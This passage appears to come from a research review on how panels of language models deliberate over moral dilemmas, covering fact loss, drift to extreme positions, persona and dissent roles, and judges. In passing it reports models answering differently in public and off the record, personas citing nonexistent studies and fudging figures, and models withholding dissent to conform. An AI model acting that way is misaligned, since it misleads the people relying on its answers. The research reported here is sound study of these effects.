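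A discussion can also lose considerations that its members started with. The fact-tracking experiment by Wan and colleagues shows how much of that loss comes from interaction. In the news cases, fully connected groups of GPT-4.1 lost 67.8% of the critical facts in three rounds, while copies that revised their answers without contact lost 19.2%. Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 groups lost 35% and 28%.

Any summary has to omit something, and a model may still have considered a fact that it left out of its message. But GPT-5 judged that the facts that survived anywhere in the group gave a misleading picture in 64.5% of the ethics cases and 58.4% of the news cases. Groups also reached the wrong verdict in 19.2% of a set of clear-cut ethics cases. The researchers had chosen cases that a lone model with all the facts got right, so the groups had no room to do better, which makes this figure sound worse than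 it is. Telling the copies to be stubborn kept their positions apart but saved few additional facts, so a panel can stay divided while losing the information its members would need to disagree well.

Consistency between reasons and conclusions is another possible measure. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, uses the Deliberative Reason Index, which political scientists developed for citizens' assemblies. Participants rate a list of considerations and rank some policies, before and after the discussion. For every pair, the index compares how similar their ratings are with how similar their rankings are:

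DRI = 1 − (2/m) Σ |ρ(Cᵢ, Cⱼ) − ρ(Pᵢ, Pⱼ)|.

Here m is the number of pairs, and ρ is the rank correlation between two participants' considerations C or policy preferences P. If both correlations are 0.2, the pair scores a perfect 1 even though the two people disagree about most things, because they disagree about policies as much as they do about considerations. If the correlation is 0.8 for considerations but only 0.2 for policies, they score 1 − 2 × 0.6 = −0.2.

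Flechtner reports on 1,980 runs with groups of five models, on 12 topics that real assemblies had discussed. The models' discussions scored about as well as people's on an automated measure of respect, justification and engagement. But the models' consistency rose by only 0.029 with detailed instructions on how to deliberate, compared with 0.099 for people, and the rise was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Consistency rose most on a question about a local bridge and fell on Swiss healthcare reform and a Swedish city's policy on begging. The models had only two rounds of discussion, and groups that start out nearly alike may have little room to improve.

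The index can't detect whether members' views have become more extreme or more alike. Five copies of a model with identical, absolute views would have correlations of 1 throughout and a perfect score. Flechtner therefore also measures how far apart the members' answers are. The models began with about a third of the diversity of the human groups. In a small pilot, they were given profiles based on real participants' views, which raised their starting diversity above the human level but did not improve consistency.

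The remaining option is to compare models with people who have already deliberated, which the players behind the human baseline had not. Flechtner cites one such comparison, in which Kreia Umbelino and Veri tested 54 models individually against 526 assembly participants. On the same index, the models averaged 0.18 and the people 0.34. For the self-driving car dilemmas, somebody would first have to collect people's answers after discussion. The comparison should then use the whole spread of those answers, because a panel could match their average and still lose every minority view.

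## Roles that represent moral views

When a panel of models settles on one answer, it can lose every minority view its members started with. A designer can try to prevent this by giving one model a moral-view role, which tells it to defend a minority view even if it would have answered differently on its own. The survey *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026) treats such a viewpoint as part of a participant's persona, which it defines as the characteristics "independent of" the participant's functional role.

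Utilitarianism and deontology are the obvious theories to assign. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) describes two others that appear on such panels. Virtue ethics is about what kind of person one should be, and care ethics bases moral judgments on relationships and responsibilities instead of universal rules.

Zohny (2025), in *Simulating Ethics*, gives an unusually detailed template. Each persona has a file listing its core principle, the questions it asks, its decision criteria, its tone and its "forbidden moves", which are lines of reasoning it avoids. An instruction for a deontologist, written here to illustrate those fields, might read:

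> You are the deontologist on a panel of five. Your principle is that some ways of treating people are wrong even when they lead to the best outcome. For each option, ask whether it uses anyone merely as a means, and whether everyone could follow the rule behind it. Reject any option that fails either test. Never accept a harm only because a benefit outweighs it. Change your vote only if someone shows that your principle supports another option, not because the others disagree with you. End each turn with your vote and the strongest objection that nobody has answered.

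Most of this describes what a deontologist thinks, but the two sentences about changing votes are aimed at extremization. Without them, a panel member might talk about duties but change its vote as easily as any other. Sachdeva and van Nuenen's instruction to emphasise empathy had a similar weakness.

### What a standing advocate can change

When a minority model switched sides in the Groningen debates, it stopped arguing for its old view, so the next round contained fewer reasons for that side. Assigning a model to represent a moral view should prevent this, because that model keeps arguing for the view and repeats its objection every round until someone answers it.

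If the advocate persuades none of the other four models, a majority rule produces the same decision as before, by four votes to one, and the group's AMCEs don't change. A unanimity rule produces no decision. The advocate's view can shape the group's decisions only if the advocate persuades others or the decision rule gives minorities some weight.

Persuasion can also go too far, as the DeGroot model of averaging shows. Suppose four flexible members all start at +1 on a scale from −3 to +3, while one advocate stays at −3 regardless of what they say. Each flexible member then moves according to

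x(k+1) = x(k) + ε(−3 − x(k)).

If ε is 0.1, the gap to the advocate shrinks by 10% each round. After five rounds the four members have moved from +1 to about −0.64, and with enough rounds they would reach −3, so the advocate has reversed the direction of the drift. Adding a second advocate fixed at +3 would bring the flexible members to 0 instead. In general, they end up at the average of the advocates' positions, wherever they began.

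Language models don't average this mechanically, and Qwen's argument about the children's responsibility didn't change any other model's position. But the calculation suggests that advocates should come in opposing pairs, and that whoever picks them has a lot of influence over the answer.

### Pairs of deontologists and utilitarians

Keshmirian and colleagues ran the most direct test of moral-view roles in their work on the Utilitarian Boost. The first version of their paper only suggested assigning starting positions, but they later ran the experiment and reported it on their conference poster. They instructed models to reason in a deontological, utilitarian or neutral way and had them discuss dilemmas in pairs. Pairs of deontologists shifted toward utilitarian judgment during the discussion by 0.377 (p = 0.010), while mixed pairs shifted away from it by 0.323 (p < 0.0001). The p-values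 are the probabilities of seeing shifts at least this large if the discussion had no effect.

The poster doesn't state the units, but the shifts are modest whether they are in log-odds or points on the 1-to-7 scale. The researchers' main analyses use log-odds. If these figures do too, the odds of a higher rating rose by 46% in the deontological pairs and fell by 28% in the mixed ones. If the figures are points on the scale, both shifts are about a third of a point.

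Still, the result for the mixed pairs is surprising, because compromise alone would leave their average rating unchanged. If a utilitarian who starts at 6 and a deontologist who starts at 2 meet in the middle, both end at 4, which was already their average. (Compromise can change the log-odds slightly even when the average rating stays the same.) The average fell, so something other than compromise pushed the mixed pairs toward the deontological side. The deontological pairs had drifted upward, so mixing the roles reversed the direction of the shift rather than just stopping it.

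The deontological pairs suggest that telling every member to respect the rule against killing would not reliably prevent drift. Two models with that sort of instruction still drifted toward accepting the harm, although they may well have ended up less accepting of it than models without the instruction.

What pushed the mixed pairs down is unclear, because the poster reports no result for two utilitarians. Several explanations predict different things about that missing pair:

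| Explanation | Two deontologists | Mixed pair | Two utilitarians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members meet in the middle | No change | No change | No change |
| Discussion always favours the greater good | Up | Up | Up |
| Discussion favours the greater good unless a deontologist has a utilitarian to argue against | Up | Down | Up |
| Roles wear off, and models return to their usual view | Up | Down | Down |
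| Reported result | Up | Down | None |

If roles wear off during a discussion, that could explain both published results, even if neither member of a pair influenced the other. Suppose a model without a role usually finishes a discussion at 3, a deontological role makes it start at 1.5, and a utilitarian role makes it start at 6. Two deontologists would then rise from 1.5 toward 3, and a mixed pair would fall from an average of 3.75 toward 3. This is the hidden anchor of Pokharel and Dantu again, with the role setting where the model starts and its training setting where it ends up.

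The two remaining explanations have different implications for using mixed roles as a safeguard. If the deontologist's arguments produced the result, mixed roles are an effective safeguard. If the roles stopped influencing the models, a mixed pair would end up with the same views as a pair without roles and would still show the Utilitarian Boost.

Keshmirian and colleagues call the mixing of moral frameworks "a promising way to undo the Utilitarian Boost", but their figures don't quite establish that, because the baseline has changed. They measure the Boost by comparing a group with the same model alone, whereas they measure these shifts by comparing a pair's joint rating with its first-round ratings, when the models already had their roles. A utilitarian role probably raises the first-round ratings, so a mixed pair's rating could fall by this much and still end above what the model would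 give alone. Reporting the final ratings of all the pairs next to those of a lone model without a role would show whether mixing undoes the Boost.

### Two panels on ventilators

Sacrificial dilemmas offer a single choice between harm and refusal, and two theories cover most of the disagreement. Zohny tried a larger set of roles on a policy question. His system, ADEPT, runs a panel of six personas, all played by OpenAI's o3 model. A health region in England has 32 ventilators for 58 patients, and the panel must recommend one of four policies:

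- Reassessment: patients with the best chance of survival get ventilators, and doctors check every 48 hours whether to move a ventilator to someone else.
- Lottery: patients rank by prognosis, and a lottery that favours deprived areas and health service staff breaks ties.
- One-shot: patients keep their ventilators unless treatment becomes futile.
- Essential workers: the same as reassessment, with extra points for essential workers.

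The personas make opening statements, rebut one another and then vote by secret ballot. Zohny ran the debate twice, replacing two of the six personas the second time.

| Persona | First panel | Second panel |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist | Reassessment | Lottery |
| Intensive-care nurse | Reassessment | Lottery |
| Virtue ethicist | Lottery | One-shot |
| Disability-rights advocate | Lottery | Lottery |
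| Catholic bioethicist | Lottery | Not on panel |
| Care ethicist | Lottery | Not on panel |
| Deontologist | Not on panel | One-shot |
| Legal adviser | Not on panel | Lottery |

The lottery won four to two in both debates, but the arguments for it differed. In the first, its supporters appealed to trust between patients and staff, and argued that it is wrong to let one patient die so that another can have the machine. In the second, the legal adviser argued that no English authority supports withdrawing treatment solely to give it to someone else. According to the paper's abstract, the new membership changed the final positions of all four personas who stayed. However, only three of them changed their votes, since the disability-rights advocate chose the lottery both times.

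The consequentialist's switch shows that a role can leave the verdict largely open. In the first debate, this persona estimated that the benefit of moving ventilators outweighed the harm to staff by about six to one. In the second, it concluded that lost public trust, lawsuits and staff leaving their jobs outweighed the extra survivors. It applied the same theory both times, with different estimates. In *Press Replay on Ethics*, a Uehiro Oxford Institute blog post about the study, Zohny warns that the personas sometimes cited studies that don't exist and fudged their figures. The role required the model to add up harms and benefits but let it invent the sizes of both, so a model under pressure to agree could choose estimates that support whatever answer the others prefer.

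The roles did raise varied considerations. The disability-rights advocate objected that researchers had validated the prognosis scores on people without disabilities. The deontologist argued that giving some groups extra weight in a lottery denies patients equal respect. The nurse proposed a trial of five to seven days on a ventilator instead of the 48-hour check. Six copies of a model without roles might have raised some of these points, but Zohny did not run such a panel.

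Two runs can show that something is possible, in this case that panels with different members can reach the same policy by different routes. They can't show that the new members caused the three changes of vote. The model's answers were partly random, and Zohny didn't run either panel a second time. Suppose each persona has a one-in-four chance of voting differently when the same panel runs again. Then three or more of the four would change about 5% of the time by luck. If the chance is one in two, they would do so 31% of the time. (This treats the personas as independent, though in fact they read one another's arguments, which makes several changes at once more likely.)

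Replacing two members at once also makes it unclear which one mattered. *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026) avoids this problem by varying only one of its two models. It gives that model six ethical frameworks in turn, from utilitarianism to libertarianism, and looks at how much each framework changes the final allocation and the other model's counterproposals.

Neither ADEPT debate measured extremization, because the personas voted only at the end. A secret ballot before the opening statements would provide only a partial baseline, because the designer who assigns the views also chooses the group's starting average. The more useful comparison is with the same models' answers without roles.

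### Do models stay in role?

A model assigned to advocate a moral view is useful only if it keeps advocating that view. In 2024, Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney, who later worked on the Utilitarian Boost study, published a paper on what they called "persona inconstancy", which includes conformity. *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion* (2025) cites their work as evidence that persona prompts are unstable, especially in groups. It proposes instead a "belief box", an explicit record of what the model is committed to believing, which experimenters can at least check for changes.

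Personas also drifted in Fadel and colleagues' solo runs, so group pressure isn't the only cause of drift. Repeating the role's instructions every round might help with drift that occurs without a group, but shielding the role from the other members wouldn't.

A persona can keep its manner while giving up its position. In *The Social Laboratory* (2025), personas kept distinct profiles whether a debate lasted three rounds or seven. For example, an "Evidence-Driven Analyst" consistently reported more cognitive effort than a "Values-Focused Ethicist". Yet the models tended to converge, on contentious topics as well as milder ones. Only the position matters for preventing extremization, and a transcript full of talk about values may give a false impression that a persona still holds its assigned view.

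An experimenter can measure this directly. *From Single to Societal* (2025) pairs models with different personas and defines a conformity rate,

C(p₁ → p₂) = (number of cases where p₁ adopts p₂'s stance) / N,

where N is the total number of cases. That study applies it to personas such as different genders, but the same measure would work for ethical theories. If a deontologist adopted the utilitarian's stance in 60% of cases and the utilitarian adopted the deontologist's in 10%, seating one of each would not make a balanced panel.

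*Synthetic Socratic Debates* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that personas differ in how readily they concede. The study used 131 disputes about relationships from a Reddit forum. Four models judged who was more to blame in each dispute, on a scale from 1 (the post's author) to 5 (the other people). Each model judged the disputes as 500 personas, which combined age, gender, country, social class, political ideology and personality. When two personas disagreed about a case, they debated it for up to five rounds.

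A persona's ideology and personality affected the verdicts most. Libertarian-left personas blamed the author least and authoritarian-right personas most, while social class made no significant difference. Human annotators averaged exactly 3 on these cases, but for three of the four models, all except Qwen3, every persona group's average stayed on the author-blaming side of 3. GPT-4o averaged 2.86 without a persona.

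An average like this can hide disagreement on individual cases, and the personas evidently disagreed often enough to have cases to debate. Personas also sometimes have a stronger effect, as GPT-4o's reversal on social status in the Moral Machine test showed. Even so, a panel of varied demographic personas may be less diverse than it looks, because they can all share the underlying model's leaning. A designer who wants opposing positions should probably assign them directly.

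In the debates, libertarian personas reached consensus most often, while authoritarian ones argued longer and agreed less. When a debate ended in agreement, personas low in openness, agreeableness and extraversion were more likely to have kept their original answer. This matters in practice because Zohny's template has a field for tone. If a designer writes a stern deontologist and a warm care ethicist, the deontologist may win more debates for reasons unrelated to the merits of deontology. Giving every role the same tone would remove that advantage with no downside.

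A model can also keep its role in public but drop it in private. *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (2026) varies models' institutional roles and relationships, and collects both a public and an off-the-record answer at every turn. In the clearest cases, the model openly states off the record which social constraint shaped its public answer. Some difference between the two answers is harmless when a model is assigned a moral view, because it is arguing that view on instruction. But the designer has to decide which answer counts as the vote. The public answers represent the assigned views, while the private ones give the models' own judgment after hearing those views. Counting the private answers would make the roles a source of arguments only, so a model could not decide the outcome by refusing to move from its assigned view.

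### Who chooses the seats and their weights?

A designer of moral-view roles has to choose which theories to include and how much weight to give each one. A person who is unsure which moral theory is true faces a similar choice. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Ord, 2021) describes a moral parliament, an imaginary chamber where delegates for each theory debate, bargain and vote. Theories that the person believes more strongly get more influence.

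This scheme would fail under an ordinary majority vote. If someone has 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in deontology, the utilitarian delegates would win every vote and have no reason to bargain. So the delegates act as though each option's chance of winning equals its share of the vote. Suppose each side values its own favourite at 1, the other side's favourite at 0 and a compromise at 0.7. If everyone votes for their favourite, the utilitarians expect a value of 0.6 and the deontologists 0.4. Both do better with the compromise, so both vote for it. This is attractive for a group that tends toward absolute rules because it gives the majority a reason to moderate its position before the vote.

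Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler propose building such a chamber out of language models, which they call an Automated Parliament. Each theory has a delegate made of three models. A generator writes an answer, a modifier rewrites the other delegates' answers to suit its own theory while keeping them acceptable to the rest, and an evaluator scores the results from 0 to 1. After every other delegate has modified an answer A, its total score is

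S(A) = Σ wⱼ sⱼ(A),

where sⱼ is theory j's score and wⱼ is the weight, or credence, that the designer gives that theory. The answer with the highest total wins.

The proposal is also designed to keep models from dropping their role to get high ratings from every evaluator. During training, a modifier gets a bonus when its version wins, but only if its own theory's evaluator rates that version above a threshold. A deontological modifier that recommended killing one person to save five would get a low rating from its own evaluator and little or no bonus, even if the other evaluators rated the answer highly.

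Only the parliament's scoring has been tested, not whether its delegates reach good compromises or resist extremization. Ouwerx and colleagues showed three chatbots 40 answers with human-assigned scores for deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics, then had them score 20 new ones. The error was 57.3% lower than for chatbots asked for a single score without any examples. The comparison changed both the use of a parliament and the use of examples, so the examples alone could explain the improvement.

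The formula also illustrates the main objection to moral-view roles, which is that the designer determines the outcome by choosing the roles and their weights. Suppose pushing someone in front of a trolley scores 0.9 under utilitarianism, 0 under deontology and 0.3 under virtue ethics, while a less certain attempt to warn the people on the track scores 0.6, 0.8 and 0.8. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the warning wins by 0.70 to 0.51. With weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the push wins by about 0.83 to 0.62. The scores are the same in both cases, so the designer's weights determine whether the panel recommends killing someone. The panel's verdict may then have no more authority than the designer's opinion, even though it appears to come from a debate. Zohny accepts much of this in the Uehiro Oxford Institute post, writing that the choice of personas "drives everything" and asking who decides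 whether a persona is representative.

Assigning weights to theories instead of seats can answer part of the objection. If each seat has an equal vote, a designer can favour a theory by dividing it across several seats. Rule consequentialism, which judges actions by rules whose general acceptance would do the most good, could be treated as a separate theory or as a version of utilitarianism. In the averaging example above, two advocates at +3 and one at −3 would bring the flexible members to +1 instead of 0. Ouwerx and colleagues want a parliament whose results don't depend on such divisions. Theory weights can achieve this, because splitting a theory with weight 0.5 into two identical delegates with 0.25 each leaves every total unchanged.

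The choice of weights is harder to defend. The best reply is that a panel without assigned roles also involves such a choice. The Groningen panel also had five seats, which the researchers filled with models whose views came from their developers' training and weren't written down anywhere. Explicit roles don't make the designer's choices neutral, but they let a critic see those choices, change them and rerun the debate to find out how much they matter.

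Zohny's eight personas could fill six seats in 28 ways, and he tried two of them. Running all 28 panels 20 times each would take 560 short debates. If the lottery won on nearly all the panels, the objection would have little force for this question. If it won on about half, any report of a single panel's verdict would need to name its members. Even the full set of panels would miss viewpoints that aren't among the eight, such as that of an indigenous health advocate, whose absence Zohny mentions. Finding those omissions probably requires asking the people the policy would affect.

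## Roles that dissent or run the discussion

A model in a dissent role argues against whatever answer the group is settling on, whereas a model in a moral-view role defends an answer of its own. A model in a procedural role works on the rules of the discussion without arguing for or against any answer.

In the Groningen dilemma about the children and the elderly pedestrians, four models voted to drive on and kill the children, and Qwen soon joined them. A dissenter would have kept arguing for the children, regardless of its first vote. A moderator would not have taken a side, but it could have delayed the final vote until some model answered Qwen's point that children bear less responsibility.

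Neither role could have affected the dilemmas on which all five models agreed immediately, because under the Groningen rules the program skipped the discussion. Such agreement was most common on number of lives and species, the two contrasts where the group came closest to an absolute rule. A safeguard for these cases would have to start a discussion even when all the models already agreed.

### Assigned and sincere dissent among people

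Groups of people sometimes appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the prevailing opinion. In experiments published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared such advocates with people who sincerely held a minority view. The sincere dissenters prompted more original thinking in the rest of the group.

*Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (Han and Martelaro, 2026) cites two likely reasons from earlier research. People argue less persuasively for points they don't believe, and their colleagues may come to dislike them for constantly objecting. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) adds that an advocate cannot represent doubts the real minority hasn't expressed.

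A model can dissent without risking friendships in the group, so several teams have tried giving it that role. Lee and colleagues put 96 people into groups of four, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". In one condition, a model posted a counterargument every eight turns, usually as a question. This improved the atmosphere and people's satisfaction. In another condition, the junior could also send objections privately to the model, which reworded them and posted them as its own. Juniors then took part more, but felt less safe and less satisfied.

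The discomfort presumably doesn't arise in a group made up only of models, but the difference between inventing an objection and passing one on still applies. Mansuri and colleagues found that models often withhold a dissenting answer they would give in private, so a moderator could query each member separately and post the objections without saying who raised them. This untested approach would give the group sincere dissent without telling any member to pretend.

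Han and Martelaro's own experiment suggests that some of the benefit doesn't require a dissenter. They asked 45 design students to improve a website where residents report problems such as potholes. Some students then reviewed their proposals unaided, some read written steps for thinking through conflicts between the people affected, and some faced a deliberately adversarial AI agent that raised those people's objections. The written steps and the agent both led to more reconsideration and more improvements than unaided review. Students with the agent also produced and discarded more new ideas, while those with the written steps produced fewer. The students worked alone, so the experiment didn't test group pressure. Still, tests of a dissent role should include a condition where the models get only a list of hard questions, which takes much less computation.

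The largest of these experiments used a task with a correct answer. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) had 138 groups of three strangers choose the best of three job candidates. Each group had to pool facts held by individual members, as in the job-candidate experiment that Sunstein describes. A model facilitated the discussion but was not told which candidate was best. After each new message, it scored how useful it would be to summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member or play devil's advocate, and it intervened only if the highest score was above 70 out of 100. Rapid agreement without any objections raised the score for devil's advocacy.

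With the model's help, 56.5% of groups unanimously chose the right candidate, compared with 32.6% without it. The result was the same whether the model addressed the whole group or each person privately. Córdova and colleagues did not test the three interventions separately, so it is unclear how much the dissent contributed, if anything.

The facilitated groups also had more than four times the odds of a unanimous vote and sent nearly 60% more messages expressing agreement. More agreement is welcome when it depends on finding the right candidate. But when every model has read the same description of a moral dilemma, the group has few facts left to uncover, and a facilitator that makes unanimity more likely could strengthen the drift to extreme positions.

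### What one dissenter does to other models

*Silence Is Not Consensus* (2025) describes a dissenter for groups of models that answer medical questions. This "catfish agent" challenges the other models when they agree without much debate, and it adjusts how strongly it intervenes based on the difficulty of the case. Groups with the agent outperformed the systems they were compared with. But the medical questions had known correct answers, so the result shows that dissent can expose mistakes, not that it can moderate moral positions.

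In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) used 78 moral dilemmas, each with two options and a scale from 1 (strongly prefer A) to 7 (strongly prefer B). One copy of a model answered first, then read arguments from three other copies and answered again. The researchers had told those three copies to argue from particular points on the scale. They recorded the probability the model gave to each of the seven answers, so they could detect a loss of confidence even when the final answer stayed the same.

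The table shows how often the first copy abandoned its initial answer, meaning it gave that answer a probability below one half after reading the arguments.

| Model | No peer opposes | One opposes | Two oppose | All three oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19% | 10% | 3% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 13% | 9% | 9% | 37% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18% | 10% | 19% | 60% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5% | 2% | 2% | 14% |
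| Qwen-3.7-Max | 17% | 11% | 9% | 52% |
| Phi-4 | 18% | 20% | 56% | 90% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 35% | 66% | 85% | 93% |

The more capable models gave in much less often when they had a single ally. GPT-4o gave up its answer in 43% of trials when all three peers opposed it, but in only 3% when one of the three took its side. The psychologist Solomon Asch found something similar in people, who conform much less to a majority when one other person breaks from it. So a dissent role could be useful even if it persuades no one, because it may stop another model that disagrees with the majority from giving in. In a Groningen debate that starts four to one, an assigned dissenter would give the lone model an ally.

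The column for one opponent, which represents a member of the majority who hears a single dissenter, is less encouraging. The five more capable models abandoned their answers less often there than when nobody objected. Opposition may have hardened their views, or the dissenter may have kept them from moving to a more extreme answer. The second explanation is possible because the supporters did not all argue from exactly the model's own position. With three supporters, a model might have moved from a 5 to a 6 or 7, which also counts as abandoning its answer. If that happened often, the dissenter prevented the kind of drift that a safeguard is meant to stop. Wang and Koch do not report the direction of those moves, though their data should contain it.

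The experiment also roughly tests whether models argue better for views they hold. Every peer was a copy of the same model, so a peer arguing far from the first copy's answer was also arguing far from what it would probably have said without instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated 175 of the messages for persuasiveness from 1 to 7, and the average fell from 3.96 for peers that shared the first copy's position to 2.64 for those six points away. Judging by these ratings, models too seem to argue worse for views they don't hold, so a model that really disagrees may make a better dissenter than one acting on instructions.

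### A mild dissenter or a distant one?

In a simpler experiment, Wang and Koch reminded a model of its initial answer and showed it one argument for a different position. They measured how far the model's average rating moved towards that position, and divided this by the distance d between the position and the initial answer:

share of the gap closed = M / d.

Here M is the movement in scale points. The share was usually larger for arguments within two points of the model's answer than for those four or more points away, and Wang and Koch conclude that models accept nearby views and resist distant ones. But a small share of a large gap can still be a large movement. The last two columns give rough estimates of the movement for a mild and a distant dissenter, calculated by multiplying the published shares by 2 and by 5.

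| Model | Share closed, near | Share closed, far | Points moved by a mild dissenter | Points moved by a distant dissenter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Phi-4 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 0.50 | 0.21 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.8 | 1.9 |
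| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.1 | 1.4 |

On these estimates, the mild dissenter moves three models further than the distant one does, the distant one moves three others further, and the two move Phi-4 and Qwen-3.7-Max about equally far. These results don't support a general rule about distance.

The kind of movement did differ, because models almost never adopted the position of a distant argument. At a distance of four points, GPT-4o's probability for its initial answer fell by 0.305, while its probability for the position in the argument rose by only 0.001. The model became less sure and spread its probability over other answers. That may be the better outcome for preventing extremization, since the aim is to make an absolute position less absolute, and switching to the opposite extreme would not do that.

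The comparison leaves out the mild dissenter that an extreme group most needs. If a model started at 7, Wang and Koch counted an argument for 5 or 6 as reinforcement, because it falls on the same side of the scale, and analysed it separately. Yet an objection such as "save the humans, but not when they caused the danger" could keep a group from adopting "always save humans". This exclusion also means that the near and far columns come partly from different dilemmas, since only a model with a moderate initial answer could have an opponent two points away.

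The experiment with three peers also leaves the effect of distance unclear. Wang and Koch write that models discounted distant peers, but their published table mostly suggests the opposite. For example, when all three peers opposed GPT-4o, each extra point of distance lowered its confidence in its initial answer by a further 0.066.

### When the dissenter pulls the group too far

A dissenter with a fixed position is just an advocate, and the averaging example in the section on moral-view roles showed that one immovable advocate can eventually drag everyone to its own end of the scale. A dissent role should avoid this because its target moves with the group. Suppose the other members all stand at x on a scale from −3 to +3, and the dissenter always argues for the mirror image, −x. If the members move a fraction ε of the way towards it each round, then

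x(k+1) = x(k) + ε(−x(k) − x(k)) = (1 − 2ε) x(k).

With ε = 0.1, a group that starts at +2 moves to about +0.66 after five rounds and approaches 0 in the long run. An advocate fixed at −3 would move the same group to about −0.05 after five rounds, and the group would eventually approach −3.

The mirror-image dissenter cannot push the group to the opposite extreme, but it pulls every group towards neutral, including one that has good reasons for an extreme answer, such as refusing to kill a healthy patient for organs. Its instructions therefore need a stopping condition. For example, the dissenter could raise its best objection, judge whether the reply answers it, and stop objecting if it does. Córdova and colleagues' score threshold similarly keeps the model from dissenting when dissent would add little.

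In *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) simulated populations of 104 agents and instructed a few "extremists" never to move from the end of a seven-point scale. In a scenario about a financial crisis, the population's average on four questions, such as whether to withdraw money from the bank, began at about 3.6. It rose by 2.80 points with one extremist and by 2.83 with either five or ten.

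These figures may overstate the power of one stubborn agent. Once the extremists' own ratings are subtracted, the other agents finished at about 6.37 with one extremist and 6.34 with ten. If extremists caused the shift, ten should have had more effect than one, unless one was already enough to produce the maximum. Alternatively, discussing a banking crisis may make agents more fearful whether or not an extremist takes part. Chen and colleagues compared the final ratings with a survey from before any interaction, so the experiment can't separate these explanations. Running the same conversations without an extremist would separate them.

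Their experiment with a repeated prisoner's dilemma includes a control without extremists, which the opinion scenarios lack. In this game, two players do well if both cooperate, but each gains by defecting while the other cooperates. GPT-5.5 agents cooperated 95.4% of the time without extremists and 83.0% when five of the 104 agents always defected. Those five alone would lower the rate only to about 91%, so the ordinary agents must have cooperated less too. This is fairly good evidence that a few fixed agents can change how others behave, though retaliation makes sense in this game.

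The underlying model also mattered a great deal. With five extremists in an election scenario, populations of GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus shifted by 2.8 to 2.9 points, while a population of Claude Sonnet 4.6 shifted by 0.9. Dissenter instructions that work well on a panel of one model could therefore be far too strong or too weak on a panel of another.

Nobody seems to have added a dissent role to the Groningen debates or to the discussions that produced the Utilitarian Boost. In Keshmirian and colleagues' groups of three, an experimenter could replace one copy with a dissenter, but would have to leave its rating out of the result. Otherwise, two copies at 5 and a dissenter at 2 would average 4, even though neither copy had changed its rating. The dissenter also shouldn't have a vote under a unanimity rule, because it could then block every decision by dissenting as instructed.

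### Judges that take sides

Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) found in *Arbiters of Ambivalence* that acting as a judge can make a model less neutral, even though a judge seems safer than a dissenter because it has no position to defend. They collected questions on which people disagree, including 143 moral dilemmas, and gave them to five models in different roles. A model answering directly could agree, disagree or call the question debatable. A model acting as a judge read arguments for both sides and could declare a tie. In the debate condition, two copies of a model argued opposite sides for three rounds before a third copy judged them.

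For the moral dilemmas, the table shows how many percentage points the share of neutral answers rose or fell compared with answering directly.

| Model | Judge compares two answers | Judge scores each answer alone | Judge decides a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −45 | +13 | −57 |
| GPT-4o | −54 | −42 | −53 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −34 | −4 | −30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −58 | −28 | −3 |
| Mistral 7B | −69 | −58 | −67 |

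The debates had little effect on these verdicts. When Radharapu and colleagues swapped the debaters and kept the same judge, the share of ties across all topics changed by at most seven percentage points. Swapping the judge changed it by more than fifty, from around 10% with Claude 3.5 Haiku to over 60% with the smaller Llama. The judges often used utilitarian reasoning in moral dilemmas, for instance by preferring to save more lives. A panel with such a judge could drift to an extreme even if its members stayed evenly divided, because the judge would resolve each split the same way.

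For every model, scoring each answer separately preserved more neutrality than comparing the answers directly. But equal scores don't necessarily mean that the judge considered both options defensible, so separate scoring may not be a reliable fix. The judges weighed the quality of reasoning and presentation heavily, and often declared a tie when both sides were well written.

These are old models, and a newer judge may behave differently. Neutrality isn't always right either, as Radharapu and colleagues acknowledge. A car, for example, may have to either swerve or stay on course. But when no immediate decision is necessary, a judge should be able to return "unresolved" with the best argument on each side. The prompt must offer this option explicitly, because GPT-4o usually picked a side if the prompt didn't mention neutrality, even when answering directly.

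### Instructions, moderators and casting

The mildest procedural change is to tell the participants how to deliberate well. *Can LLMs deliberate?* (2026) introduces DelibSim, the simulation environment behind the 1,980 runs described earlier. Its basic prompt told five models that they were in a citizens' assembly and should deliberate. A longer prompt added instructions to give reasons, respect and engage with one another's views, and aim for the common good. It ended with "Do not seek premature consensus or try to average positions."

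The longer prompt produced the 0.029 gain in consistency described earlier, over models that filled in the survey twice with no discussion. That gain is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.005), but it depends on the choice of topics. When Flechtner resampled the twelve topics, the plausible range for the gain was −0.004 to 0.076. Moral dilemmas are more like the ethically complex topics, where the effect was negative, than like the bridge question.

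The warning against premature consensus had no visible benefit for diversity either. The members' answers ended only slightly further apart with both prompts, and the increase was smaller with the longer prompt. The five models already agreed, so an instruction not to converge couldn't do much.

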